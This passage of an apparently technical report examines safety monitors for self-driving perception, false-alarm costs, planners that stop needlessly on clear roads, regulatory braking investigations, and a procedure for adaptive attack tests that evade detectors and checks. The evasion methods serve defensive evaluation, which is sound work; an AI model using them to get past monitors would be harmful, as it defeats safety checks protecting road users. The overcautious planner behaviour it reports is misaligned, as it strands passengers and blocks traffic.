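The second channel can also be another neural network. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) compare the objects detected by several perception models that use different sensors. Comparing every object would produce constant disagreements, because a lidar usually has a longer range and a wider view than a camera. Their function monitor therefore compares only objects inside a safe zone around the vehicle. The zone changes with speed, steering angle and braking distance.

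Within the zone, the monitor matches the objects detected by each model by class, distance and size. A hazard analysis sets how much the detections may differ. If one model deviates too far, a voter excludes it before the system combines the remaining outputs. A majority of the models must confirm each object, so the other models can outvote the only one that has detected a pedestrian.

A separate anomaly monitor checks for scenes unlike those in the training data. If it finds one, the system is designed to switch to a simpler detector without AI, which groups lidar points and fits geometric shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. This fallback resembles the detector in Perception Simplex, but it takes over only after the anomaly monitor raises an alarm. If the neural networks confidently miss an object in a scene that looks ordinary, the monitor may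 never trigger the switch.

Aslam and colleagues tested the two monitors separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. To test the function monitor, they put a picture of a car on a box in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified it as a truck, while the lidar model assigned it no vehicle class. The monitor detected the disagreement once the box was inside the safe zone, and the car made an emergency stop. With only two models, the system couldn't determine by majority which was right, but stopping was sensible either way because there was a real box in the road.

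To test the anomaly monitor, a person lay down in the car's path. The monitor flagged the unusual posture and the car stopped. Aslam and colleagues then retrained the perception model on the recording. In a second test, the model recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm. This shows that the model learned from that example, but not that it would recognise other people lying in other places.

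Aslam and colleagues reported no detection or false alarm rates from these qualitative tests, and did not test the switch to the fallback. The picture of a car resembles the flat images that have fooled commercial driver-assistance systems, but it was not designed to evade the monitor. An adaptive attacker might target the safe zone instead. The test car calculated its speed and steering angle from a satellite navigation sensor, so false satellite signals that made the car seem slower could shrink the zone and delay the comparison.

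### Predicting misses from a detector's internal signals

A second channel needs its own detector, and often its own sensor. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tried to get a warning from the main detector instead. A neural network computes many arrays of intermediate numbers, called activations, before it produces any boxes. These may contain signs of difficulty, such as sparse points or heavy occlusion, even when the final object list looks normal.

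TRIM monitors CenterPoint, the lidar detector that Autoware also uses by default. It summarises each array by its mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. A small network takes the summaries of four successive frames, which span 1.5 seconds in this test, and estimates the probability that CenterPoint has missed at least one road user. Only objects up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side count, and a detection more than 3 metres from the object's true position is treated as a miss.

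Yatbaz and colleagues tested TRIM on 6,019 frames from nuScenes, of which 918 contained a miss. TRIM's ROC-AUC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for the same monitor using a single frame and 0.617 for a method that measures how far a frame's activations are from those of normal frames. The ROC-AUC for CenterPoint's own confidence was 0.436, which is worse than guessing, probably because busy frames contain more misses and more objects with high scores.

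The table shows the downside of using TRIM as an alarm. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates and the number of frames in the test.

| Frames with a miss that TRIM flags | Frames without a miss that it wrongly flags | All frames flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 28% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 55% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 68% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 79% | 18% |

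At the most sensitive setting in the table, 18 per cent of alarms are correct, compared with 15 per cent if frames were flagged at random. TRIM is therefore far too unreliable to control the brakes. The single-frame version is worse, wrongly flagging 82 per cent of normal frames at the same setting. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend TRIM only as a supplement to other evidence. Its main attraction is that it needs little computation. The final network takes 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to extract and summarise the activations.

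A version of the monitor that predicts misses half a second ahead did about as well as the version for the current frame. That could give the planner some warning, but Yatbaz and colleagues note that many misses may persist from one frame to the next. The monitor also doesn't indicate which object the detector missed or where it is.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, add a second source of information. Their monitor compares the activations of YOLOv8, a camera detector, with a description of the same image from DINO, a general vision model that learned from images without labels. The monitor converts both into lists of 64 numbers, *a* and *b*, and measures the angle between them:

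similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

Zimmermann and colleagues trained the monitor to give a high similarity when YOLOv8 had found everyone in an image and a low one when it had missed someone. The monitor rejects an image if the similarity is below 0.843, which corresponds to an angle of about 32 degrees. They chose this threshold so that the monitor would wrongly reject 5 per cent of images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone.

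The main test used 2,693 everyday photographs of people from MS COCO, not driving footage. YOLOv8 found 64.3 per cent of the people without a monitor, and 84.5 per cent of those in the images that the monitor accepted. With three methods that detect unfamiliar images, the figure was only about 65 per cent, but these methods had not learned from examples of YOLOv8's failures. A network that had learned from such examples but used only DINO is a fairer comparison, and it achieved 69.1 per cent. Most of the improvement seems to come from combining DINO with YOLOv8's activations. Replacing the angle with an ordinary classification network lowered the figure only to 83.7 per cent.

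The monitor raises the percentage of people detected by rejecting difficult images, not by finding the people YOLOv8 missed. A moving car cannot discard a frame and wait for an easier one. Even in the accepted images, YOLOv8 missed 15.5 per cent of people. Part of the monitor's success may also come from recognising crowds, where YOLOv8 is more likely to miss at least one person. If YOLOv8 independently finds each person 64.3 per cent of the time, it will find all ten people in an image only about 1 per cent of the time.

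Zimmermann and colleagues also tested unfamiliar kinds of image without changing the threshold. In bad weather, the share of people found rose from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. Across six sets of images, including sketches, cartoons and tattoos, the average rose from 29.1 to only 34.2 per cent. In their conclusion, they claim 85 per cent for both familiar and novel images, which these results contradict.

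Neither team tested its monitor against attacks. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that a disturbance designed to fool both YOLOv8 and DINO could evade their monitor. This is a real risk because an attacker who can change the image changes the input to both networks. SCEME, the context check described earlier, also used information from inside the detector, and adaptive attacks got past it in most attempts.

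### What the channels share

The table compares what is separate in each design with what could still act as a common cause.

| Design | What is separate | What the channels share | What the tests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | A geometric detector that needs no training data | Lidar data, vehicle brakes | Misses inserted into the object list, but no sensor attacks |
| Certified control (lidar) | A small checking program | Lidar data, vehicle controls | Correct and faulty filtering of lidar points, but no sensor attacks |
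| Connected Dependability Cage | Camera and lidar models, with a geometric fallback | The camera serves a model and the anomaly monitor; lidar serves a model and the fallback | A picture of a car and a person lying down, but no adaptive attacks |
| TRIM | Only the monitor's own small network | Lidar data and the detector's activations | Ordinary misses |
| Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction | A general vision model | The camera image and the detector's activations | Ordinary misses, unfamiliar image styles and bad weather |

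Sharing training data with the detector can also weaken a monitor. Zimmermann and colleagues trained their monitor on YOLOv8's successes and failures on photographs from YOLOv8's own training data. A detector usually makes fewer mistakes on images it was trained on, so the monitor may have been trained on too few of the failures that occur on new images.

All five designs use separate algorithms, but this does not protect them from faults in the hardware and software that the channels share. If one power supply feeds both channels, its failure can disable both the main detector and its backup. A fault in shared software that delivers the lidar data could do the same. Bansal and colleagues assume that communication within their system is always on time and loses no data, so their guarantee does not cover such a fault. Duplicating the hardware lets a second computer take over when the first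 one fails, but they point out that identical copies of a system share its design errors. If both computers run the same neural network, the second will miss the same pedestrians as the first.

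## What the vehicle does after an alarm, and the cost of false alarms

Many of the checks described so far only raise an alarm. PoseGuard leaves the vehicle's response for future work, and in the stop-sign trial with two camera networks, the check only logged the alarm. The response matters as much as the check's accuracy because it determines how much harm a false alarm does and what an attacker gains by causing one.

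### Five responses

| Response | If the alarm is wrong | What an attacker gains by triggering it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the object | The planner loses a real object, and the car may hit it | A collision, without having to fool the detector |
| Keep the object and slow down | The car loses time, and hard braking may cause a rear-end crash | Slow or jerky driving for as long as the alarm lasts |
| Switch to another channel | A less capable detector takes over for no reason | A chance to attack whichever channel is weaker |
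| Ask a driver to take over | The driver has a needless interruption and may start to ignore alarms | A handover at a difficult moment, perhaps to someone who is not watching the road |
| Move to a minimal risk condition | The car stops needlessly, possibly in a traffic lane | A stranded car and a blocked road |

Deletion is the most dangerous of these, because most flagged objects are real when phantoms are rare. Suppose one object in 10,000 is a phantom, and a check flags 99 per cent of phantoms and 0.5 per cent of real objects. Out of a million objects, it flags 99 phantoms and about 5,000 real ones, so 98 per cent of the objects it deletes are real. If one object in 100 were a phantom, a third of the deleted objects would still be real. Under the earlier calculation, the vehicle should brake for anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of being a pedestrian. Deletion meets that standard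 only when phantoms are about as common as they were with EPNet, where they made up nearly 40 per cent of detections on normal data.

Switching channels helps if the second channel is harder to fool in the situation that caused the alarm. The Connected Dependability Cage, for example, is meant to switch to a simple geometric detector when a scene looks unfamiliar. An attacker who can fool the geometric detector more easily than the neural networks would trigger the switch first. Perception Simplex runs both kinds of detector instead of switching, and brakes for a threatening obstacle that only the simple one detects.

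Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues combine the last two responses in *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence* (2022). When their check predicts a disturbance, the planner must alert the driver, disengage and begin moving to a minimal risk condition. They test the check with altered stop signs and rank the attacks by outcome. An attack is fully effective if the car misses the sign and there is no alert, moderately effective if the alert comes too late for safe braking, and mildly effective if it causes an alert when the planner would have stopped for the sign anyway.

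How harmful a false alarm is depends on where it happens and how the car stops. A car braking at 2 metres per second squared from 50 km/h takes seven seconds and 48 metres to stop, which gives drivers behind it time to react, but an abrupt shutdown doesn't. BGR describes "nogo" events among the incidents that injured robotaxi test drivers. In these events, an internal problem shut down the whole autonomous system and the vehicle stopped suddenly.

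### 3,600 false alarms an hour

At ten frames a second, with 20 objects in each frame, a check that tests every object makes 10 × 20 × 3,600 = 720,000 decisions an hour. A false alarm rate of 0.5 per cent per decision would produce 3,600 false alarms an hour, or one every second. A car that stopped or called for a driver every second could not operate. To limit false alarms to one in 100 hours, the check would need a false alarm rate of no more than one in 72 million decisions.

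Real attacks would be lost among these alarms. Suppose an attacker targets the car once in 1,000 hours of driving, for five seconds, and the check flags the false object in all 50 frames. Over the 1,000 hours, the check raises 50 correct alarms and 3.6 million false ones.

When a false alarm rate is measured per track, the number of false alarms an hour depends on how many new road users the car encounters. PercepGuard wrongly flagged 5 per cent of normal tracks in real videos. At that rate, a car that encounters 500 new road users in an hour would have 25 false alarms, which is far fewer than 3,600 but still too many for a check that stops the car.

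Checking fewer objects also reduces false alarms. If only one object in 20 is close enough to the vehicle's path to affect the plan, ignoring alarms about the rest cuts 3,600 false alarms an hour to 180. PoseGuard selects objects this way, but the selection depends on predicted paths, which an attacker may also be able to change.

### Waiting for the alarm to persist

The usual remedy is to respond only when a check flags the same object in several successive frames. If false alarms are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.5 per cent cubed, or one in eight million. Each car would then have about one false alarm every 11 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would still have about 900 a day.

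But false alarms are not independent, because a shop window or an odd posture can trigger a check in frame after frame. The table therefore also includes a case in which each false alarm has an 80 per cent chance of recurring in the next frame. The same 3,600 flagged decisions an hour then form 720 runs, averaging five frames each. The last column assumes that the car travels at 50 km/h, first registers a real obstacle 18 metres ahead, and waits for the alarm to persist before braking at 6 metres per second squared.

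| Frames in a row required | Added delay | Distance travelled in that time | False alarms per hour, if independent | False alarms per hour, if 80% recur | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 3,600 | 720 | Car stops in time |
| 2 | 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 18 | 576 | Car stops in time |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 2.8 m | 0.09 | 461 | 12 km/h |
| 5 | 0.4 s | 5.6 m | under 0.001 | 295 | 24 km/h |
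| 10 | 0.9 s | 12.5 m | under 0.001 | 97 | 41 km/h |

In the more realistic case, waiting for ten frames still leaves 97 false alarms an hour, and the car hits the obstacle at 41 km/h. At 100 km/h the car would travel 25 metres during the same wait. Uber's one-second pause before hard braking, which preceded the Tempe crash, similarly left less distance for braking in exchange for fewer false alarms.

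Delay has a different effect when the check looks for phantoms. If the planner brakes for an object while the check decides whether it is real, the stopping distance stays the same however long the check takes, but the car brakes for a phantom until the check rejects it. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car loses 4 km/h in 0.2 seconds and 19 km/h in 0.9 seconds.

Slowing down gently during the wait is a useful compromise. If the car in the table brakes at 2 metres per second squared for the 0.9 seconds before it brakes hard, it hits the obstacle at 30 km/h instead of 41, with about 45 per cent less energy. If the alarm is false, the car has lost only 6 or 7 km/h. False alarms must still be fairly rare, because 720 slight slowdowns an hour would make the car unpleasant to ride in and hard for other drivers to follow.

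### Using a check to stop the car

A more sensitive check reduces the bypass rate, but it can make it easier for an attacker to stop the car. In the earlier example of 200 attack attempts, 120 fooled the detector and the check caught 90 of those. If the car makes a controlled stop after every alarm, an attacker who wants a crash succeeds at most 30 times, while one who wants to strand the car succeeds at least 90 times. If engineers make the check more sensitive so that it catches 110, those figures become 10 and 110.

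An attacker who only wants to trigger an alarm doesn't need to fool the detector. Ordinary umbrellas often triggered VOGUES, and a single false lidar point can trigger the first stage of Shadow-Catcher. Persistence rules offer little protection against this, because an object left beside the road can trigger the check throughout the car's approach.

The way a car responds to an alarm can limit the delay from a false one. A car that slows down and continues once it has passed the suspicious object loses a few seconds. One that stops and waits for the alarm to clear may never move, because the alarm can persist while the car and the object stay where they are. An attack test should therefore record how often an attacker can force a stop and how long it lasts, along with the bypass rate.

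### PlanFuzz and planners that are too cautious

Some planners stop even without an alarm or a perception error. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched for harmless-looking scenes that made planners stop or give up a manoeuvre. They gave each planner the true class, position and size of every object, so a check on the detections would have found nothing wrong.

To distinguish excessive responses from sensible ones, Wan and colleagues wrote rules, which they call planning invariants, for their testing program, PlanFuzz. One rule for lane following is that the car should keep driving if all nearby objects are stationary and outside the lane. PlanFuzz generates objects at random, moves any that don't meet the rule's conditions to the nearest permitted position, and runs the planner. It then varies the scenes that came closest to causing a stop. The planner's decision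 alone doesn't show how close a scene came, because it stays the same until the car suddenly stops. PlanFuzz also uses the numbers that the planner's code compares, such as the free width of the lane and the width of the car.

PlanFuzz found nine flaws in planners from Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware.AI. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could prevent a necessary lane change, and one could cause an emergency stop. PlanFuzz took an average of 46 seconds to find a flaw from a suitable starting scene. A general-purpose tool that varied the planner's input without the rules or the code-level guidance found none of them in 24 hours.

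One flaw came from a fixed safety margin of 0.4 metres, which Apollo 5.0 added to the edge of every stationary obstacle. In a lane 2.7 metres wide with objects just outside both edges, this left 1.9 metres, less than the 2.11 metres Apollo used as the car's width, so the planner treated an empty lane as blocked. In other cases, the planner waited for parked bicycles as if they were traffic at a junction, or treated a car following behind as an obstacle in the next lane.

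Wan and colleagues reproduced three of the flaws in a simulator with the complete driving system, running each more than ten times. In one, Autoware stopped the car on a clear road, and the car was still there half an hour later. They also manually drove a real car between a cardboard box and a rubbish bin that stood outside a marked lane. When they ran Autoware on the recording, its planner produced a stop decision in every frame. This shows that the flaw can occur with real sensor data, although the planner was not controlling the car.

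Wan and colleagues attribute one of the nine flaws to a probable programming error and the other eight to excessive caution. Those eight are hard to fix because a smaller margin may make collisions more likely. The researchers suggest margins that shrink at low speed, but they did not test this.

A check can make the problem worse if the planner responds to an alarm by widening its margins. Apollo keeps a margin of 0.4 metres on each side, so a lane 3.2 metres wide leaves 2.4 metres, which is enough for the car. If alarms about two roadside objects add another 0.3 metres on each side, only 1.8 metres remain, and the car stops and cannot continue, even though the response was meant only to slow it.

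These planners are old, though Wan and colleagues confirmed that the Apollo flaws were also present in version 6.0, the latest at the time. The evidence from commercial vehicles is weaker. Wan and colleagues cite a video of a Waymo car stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that did not block its way. They suspect the planner because the car's display showed the surrounding objects correctly, but there is no official explanation. Remote operators intervened twice and made the situation worse, and Waymo eventually sent a road assistance team.

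### Official investigations of unexpected braking

In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into needless braking by driver-assistance systems in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y, after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), drivers said the braking came without warning and often happened repeatedly during a single drive.

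NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. The closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (NHTSA, 2026), covers 695,000 vehicles and lists about 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates, roughly one for every 27 vehicles. The car typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. NHTSA identified no collisions and gave "low demonstrated hazard to drivers" as a reason for closing the case, but it added that the closure is not a finding that no safety defect exists.

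Some of Tesla's data matched the company's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. That would fit with radar having suppressed some phantom detections, but NHTSA does not draw that conclusion. In early 2022, Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

The lack of collisions is only limited reassurance for self-driving cars, because Tesla drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and nobody in a driverless car can do that. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concluded that hard braking by the self-driving system of Zoox, a robotaxi company, had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles, acknowledging that it "may have reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard",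 and NHTSA closed the case in March 2025.

The triggers in the Zoox recall resemble those that PlanFuzz found. NHTSA's recall notice (2025) gives two examples, a motorcyclist rapidly approaching from behind and a cyclist entering a nearby crossing. In both, the object was real and the system responded wrongly, so a check for phantom objects would not have prevented the braking. Someone on a motorcycle could also have caused the braking deliberately.

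Zoox had updated all the affected driverless vehicles by November 2024, and NHTSA concluded from the company's data that the update had resolved the hard braking. But SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports that Zoox test drivers said the company's modified Toyota test cars were still braking too hard in July 2026 when the system detected something incorrectly. The drivers may have been describing a different fault from the one in the recall.

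## Designing an attack test for a given check

Before engineers let a check stop a car or delete an object, they need to know how often an attacker could get past it. Test results depend heavily on whether the attack accounts for the check. Suppose two attacks each make 200 attempts against the same detector and check.

| Attack | Attempts that fool the detector | Of those, the check catches | Attempts that get past both | Bypass rate |
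|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the check | 160 (80%) | 144 (90%) | 16 | 8% |
| Adaptive | 120 (60%) | 36 (30%) | 84 | 42% |

The adaptive attack fools the detector less often than the non-adaptive attack because it also has to satisfy the check, but it gets past both the detector and the check more than five times as often. A team that ran only the non-adaptive attack would report that its check catches 90 per cent of the attacks that fool the detector.

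### How often researchers run adaptive tests

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined 13 defences published at leading machine learning conferences. Almost all the designers had run adaptive tests, yet the team got past every defence using only known techniques. Often the designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Surviving a reused attack proves little, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it.

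*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the same cycle of defences being proposed and broken over more than a decade, and concludes that no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. Most of this evidence comes from digital changes to images, so the success rates don't apply to cars, although the same testing mistakes probably occur there too.

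In research on driving systems, Shen and colleagues found an adaptive test in only three of eight defence papers, and those three used quite different methods. One team applied existing attacks to its check, a shortcut that Tramèr and colleagues criticise. Another attacked camera and lidar at the same time. The third, which designed CARLO, based its attack on the check's own assumptions about blocked laser beams.

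That survey covers papers up to 2021, and nobody seems to have repeated the count since. Among later papers, PercepGuard, VOGUES and PhySense ran adaptive tests, while TrackShield and PoseGuard did not.

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) shows how good a check can look without an attack test designed for it. The paper presents a check for driving systems that go straight from sensor data to steering and braking, with no object list in between. The check compares images from three overlapping cameras at two successive moments and classifies the current images as normal or as one of three attacks: blur caused by sound waves, coloured strips caused by electromagnetic interference, or ghost objects created by small pixel changes. It made no mistakes on 4,450 simulated samples from a route not used in training.

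The network was tested on the same three attacks it had trained on, so the test did not show whether it would recognise a fourth. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed an attacker who does not know about the check. They argue that an adaptive attack would need very precise acoustic or electromagnetic patterns, which background noise would make hard to achieve. This is plausible for the blur and the strips, but it doesn't cover the ghost objects, which they added digitally. The check raised no false alarms in 1,780 normal samples, but with that sample size the true rate could still be as high as 0.17 per cent, or about 120 false alarms an hour at 20 frames a second.

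### The procedure

A test that avoids these problems has seven steps:

1. State the attacker's goal, access and knowledge.
2. Write down what the check assumes.
3. Fix the check's threshold at an acceptable false alarm rate.
4. Define an objective that counts an attack only if it fools the detector and passes the check.
5. Search for such attacks with several methods.
6. Confirm that the search succeeds against a deliberately weakened check.
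7. Report the bypass rate and the effort behind it.

A check might compare each object's position estimated from camera data with its position estimated from lidar data, and flag the object if the two are too far apart.

### Goal, access and knowledge

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that nobody can disprove a security claim that doesn't define the attacker. For the example check, the definition might be: "The attacker can change the surface of one parked vehicle but cannot touch the car's sensors or software. The attacker knows everything about the detector and the check, and wants the vehicle to disappear from the object list for at least one second while the car is within 40 metres." A tester can then decide whether an attempt stayed within these limits and achieved the goal.

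An attack test should assume the attacker has complete knowledge of the check, despite the usual objection that this is unrealistic because manufacturers don't publish their checks. Kerckhoffs' principle (1883), from cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except a small secret, such as a key. Carlini and colleagues add that the defender must be able to replace the secret easily, and that an attacker must not be able to work it out by using the system.

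The design of a check meets neither condition. An attacker could learn it by buying a car that runs the software or observing how one responds to different objects, and the manufacturer can't invent a new check each time the design leaks. ADC's grey-box attack on SCEME also succeeded without the check's trained weights. A fresh random choice in every frame could count as a legitimate secret if the test assumes the attacker knows the probabilities. Even then, an attacker can look for a disturbance that works for most of the possible choices.

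Testing against a fully informed attacker also gives a more useful result, because a check that withstands one will withstand a less informed attacker with the same access. A check tested only against a less informed attacker may not withstand a fully informed one. Knowledge and access are separate, so a test can assume an attacker who has read all the source code but can only put up posters.

The objection is partly right, because a white-box bypass rate does not predict how often attacks will succeed on the road. Carlini and colleagues note that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars. A tester who needs to estimate everyday risk can run a second, grey-box test and report it separately.

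### What the check assumes

Checks often detect a side effect of known attacks rather than the attack itself. Tramèr and colleagues examined a check that adds random noise to an image and measures how much the classifier's scores change. It assumes that noise affects attacked images more than normal ones. That was true of the standard attacks, which either made the classifier abnormally confident or left the image so close to the boundary between two classes that a little noise changed the result.

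An attack can fool the classifier without either side effect. Tramèr and colleagues altered images until the classifier's scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The check's designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4 per cent, but this attack reduced it to between 10 and 17 per cent. When Tramèr and colleagues also made the scores match under noise, the check detected none of the attacks, and all of them still fooled the classifier.

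A tester should therefore write down each assumption as a statement that could be false. For the camera-lidar check, these include:

- The camera and the lidar do not make the same error at the same time.
- The check compares two detections of the same object.
- An attack moves the object by more than the sensors' normal disagreement.
- The alarm comes early enough to change what the car does.

Each statement suggests a different attack. An object that both sensors miss would violate the first, and a false object in line with a real one could violate the second. A series of small shifts would test the third. These attacks need different objectives, so a single adaptive attack rarely tests the whole check.

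### Fixing the threshold

The tester sets the check's alarm threshold using normal driving data, before the attack begins. Otherwise the designers could lower the bypass rate afterwards by making the check more sensitive, without counting the extra false alarms. Any rule about how many frames an alarm must last is also part of the check and has to stay fixed.

*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) reports the bypass rate at a stated false alarm rate, which is the share of attacks that fool the classifier and evade the check when the check wrongly flags 5 per cent of normal images. One target was a defence that plants weak points in a classifier so that attacks exploit them and become easy to recognise. Its designers had reported an attack success rate of 2 per cent. With the same limit on pixel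 changes, Bryniarski and colleagues achieved 100 per cent. Even when the check flagged half of all normal images, 93 per cent of their attacks succeeded.

A false alarm rate of 5 per cent is common in this research but far too high for a car. At the 720,000 object decisions an hour calculated earlier, it would produce 36,000 false alarms an hour. A usable threshold has to make the check much less sensitive, which will usually let more attacks through. A bypass rate measured at a 5 per cent false alarm rate is therefore likely to understate how often attacks would get past the check in a car.

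### An objective for the detector and the check

An attempt either succeeds or fails, but a search also needs to know when it is getting closer. Testers therefore use a loss, a number that falls as the attack approaches its goal. The general form for a disturbance *x* is

*L*(*x*) = *L*<sub>detector</sub>(*x*) + *λ* × *L*<sub>check</sub>(*x*).

The first term is low when the detector makes the error the attacker wants, and the second is low when the check finds nothing suspicious. The weight *λ* sets how much the check matters relative to the detector. The search minimizes the total over the disturbances the attacker could produce.

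An attack test that chooses disturbances by a weighted sum of the losses can choose the wrong one. Suppose the system drops a pedestrian who scores below 0.35, and the check raises an alarm when its suspicion score exceeds 0.50. The table compares three disturbances, using the two scores as the losses.

| Disturbance | Pedestrian's score | Suspicion score | Outcome | Total if *λ* = 1 | Total if *λ* = 3 |
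|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.60 | Fools the detector, but the check raises an alarm | 0.65 | 1.85 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.45 | Gets past both | 0.75 | 1.65 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.10 | Passes the check, but the detector finds the pedestrian | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Only B achieves the attacker's goal, but the search picks A when *λ* is 1 and C when it is 3. No value of *λ* makes it pick B, because B's total is lower than A's only if *λ* is above 1.67, and lower than C's only if *λ* is below 0.86. A tester who relied on this sum might conclude that nothing gets past the check.

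Bryniarski and colleagues call this problem perturbation waste, since the attack uses its limited changes on a condition it has already met. One solution is to count only how far each score exceeds its limit. The totals are then 0.10 for A, 0 for B and 0.25 for C, so the search selects B. Bryniarski and colleagues use a related method that works on one condition at a time, and a refined version that avoids undoing progress on the other. With these methods they defeated four previously unbroken defences. The classifiers' accuracy fell to zero, and the checks did worse than random guessing at telling attacked images from normal ones.

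But B passes by only 0.05 on each score, so a slight change in the light could make it fail. An objective for a physical attack should therefore require a safety margin. If the attack has to last for ten frames, the objective also has to cover all ten.

A lower loss should always mean that the attack is closer to success. Tramèr and colleagues found a subtle violation of this rule in the testing of a defence whose designers otherwise seemed to have "done everything right". The defence has a separate check for each class and accepts an image only if the check for the reported class accepts it. The designers' attack tried to satisfy the check for any wrong class, even one the classifier had not reported.

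Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class, made the classifier report it and then satisfied that class's check. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the most successful attack. The defence's accuracy under attack fell from 30 to 11 per cent, at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. More search steps and new starting points lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point, so they concluded that the remaining protection was probably real.

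### When the check has no usable gradient

Random trials are a poor way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion cases. The most efficient searches use the gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each pixel or lidar point would affect the loss. The search changes all the pixels or points slightly to lower the loss, then recalculates the gradient and repeats.

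Many checks in driving systems have no usable gradient. A rule that requires ten lidar points in a box gives the same answer for three points as for nine, so a small change usually has no effect on the result. The search fails for lack of direction, and the check appears secure. A tester can deal with this in several ways:

- As PlanFuzz does, use the number behind the decision, such as how many points the box is short of ten.
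- Calculate the gradient from a smooth approximation of the check, but judge each result with the real one. Tramèr and colleagues warn that this works only if the approximation is close.
- Search by trial and error, using only the scores or the final decisions. This needs many more attempts but no gradient.
- Develop the attack on a similar system that does have a gradient, then try it on the real one. Tramèr and colleagues found that even the best attacks of this type typically succeed less than half the time, so a failure proves little.

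The choice of attack method can reverse a test's result. One defence studied by Tramèr and colleagues deliberately made the classifier's response so jagged that its gradients were useless, and its designers reported 50 per cent accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 slightly different versions of each image, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16 per cent.

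Defences with random elements need to be tested with an attack that averages over many random choices, because an attack fitted to one choice may fail on the next. One such defence randomly discards pixels and then reconstructs the image. The type of attack its designers used left the classifier with 35 per cent accuracy. Averaging over 40 random choices at each step of the attack reduced that to 15 per cent.

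### Testing the search on a weakened check

If a search for attacks finds nothing, either the check is strong or the search is bad. The tests below, mostly adapted from recommendations by Carlini and colleagues, help tell the two apart.

| Test of the search | Expected result if the search works |
|---|---|
| Switch the check off | Every attack that fools the detector counts as a success |
| Give the check a deliberate flaw, such as ignoring objects on the left | The search finds and exploits the flaw |
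| Allow larger disturbances | The bypass rate rises, and approaches 100% with no limit |
| Double the number of search steps | The bypass rate hardly changes |
| Compare it with an attack unaware of the check | The adaptive attack gets past the check clearly more often |
| Compare gradient and trial-and-error searches on each scene | The gradient search rarely fails where trial and error succeeds |

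The deliberate flaw is especially informative because the tester knows that a way past the check exists. CARLO's designers, for example, could have made it ignore phantoms with a particular pattern of points, then checked whether their narrow search found that flaw.

Comparing an adaptive attack with one that did not account for the defence exposed another weak test. The defence mixes each image with several others before classifying it. Its designers reported 63.4 per cent accuracy against the non-adaptive attack and about 57 per cent against the adaptive one. Tramèr and colleagues took this small difference as a sign that the adaptive attack might be too weak. When they included the mixing in every step of the attack, accuracy fell to 43.9 per cent, close to the 42.5 per cent the classifier achieved without the defence.

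Passing all these tests doesn't prove that the search is good enough. Carlini and colleagues warn against treating their list as a guarantee, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic tool can replace an attack designed for the particular defence.

### Reporting the bypass rate and the effort

In the opening example, the tester should report 42 per cent as the main result, along with the two rates used to calculate it, the false alarm rate, and the attacker's access and knowledge. With 200 independent attempts, the true bypass rate could be from about 35 to 49 per cent.

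The weaker attack can still succeed in scenes where the stronger one fails. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends running many attacks and using the most successful one for each image. Suppose both attacks in the example used the same 200 scenes. If the unaware attack's 16 successes were all in scenes where the adaptive attack failed, an attacker who could use either would get past the check in 100 scenes, or 50 per cent. This share of vulnerable scenes is different from the bypass rate per attempt, so a report should give both.

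A check can be worth having if it makes attacks much harder, so a report should include the computing time, the number of times the search ran the detector and check, the strength of the disturbance and the number of physical trials. Bryniarski and colleagues needed only minutes on a single graphics card for small images, and a few hours for larger ones. Carlini and colleagues note that black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. At ten frames a second, that is almost three hours of sensor data, which is easy to produce in a simulator but hard to obtain from someone else's car.

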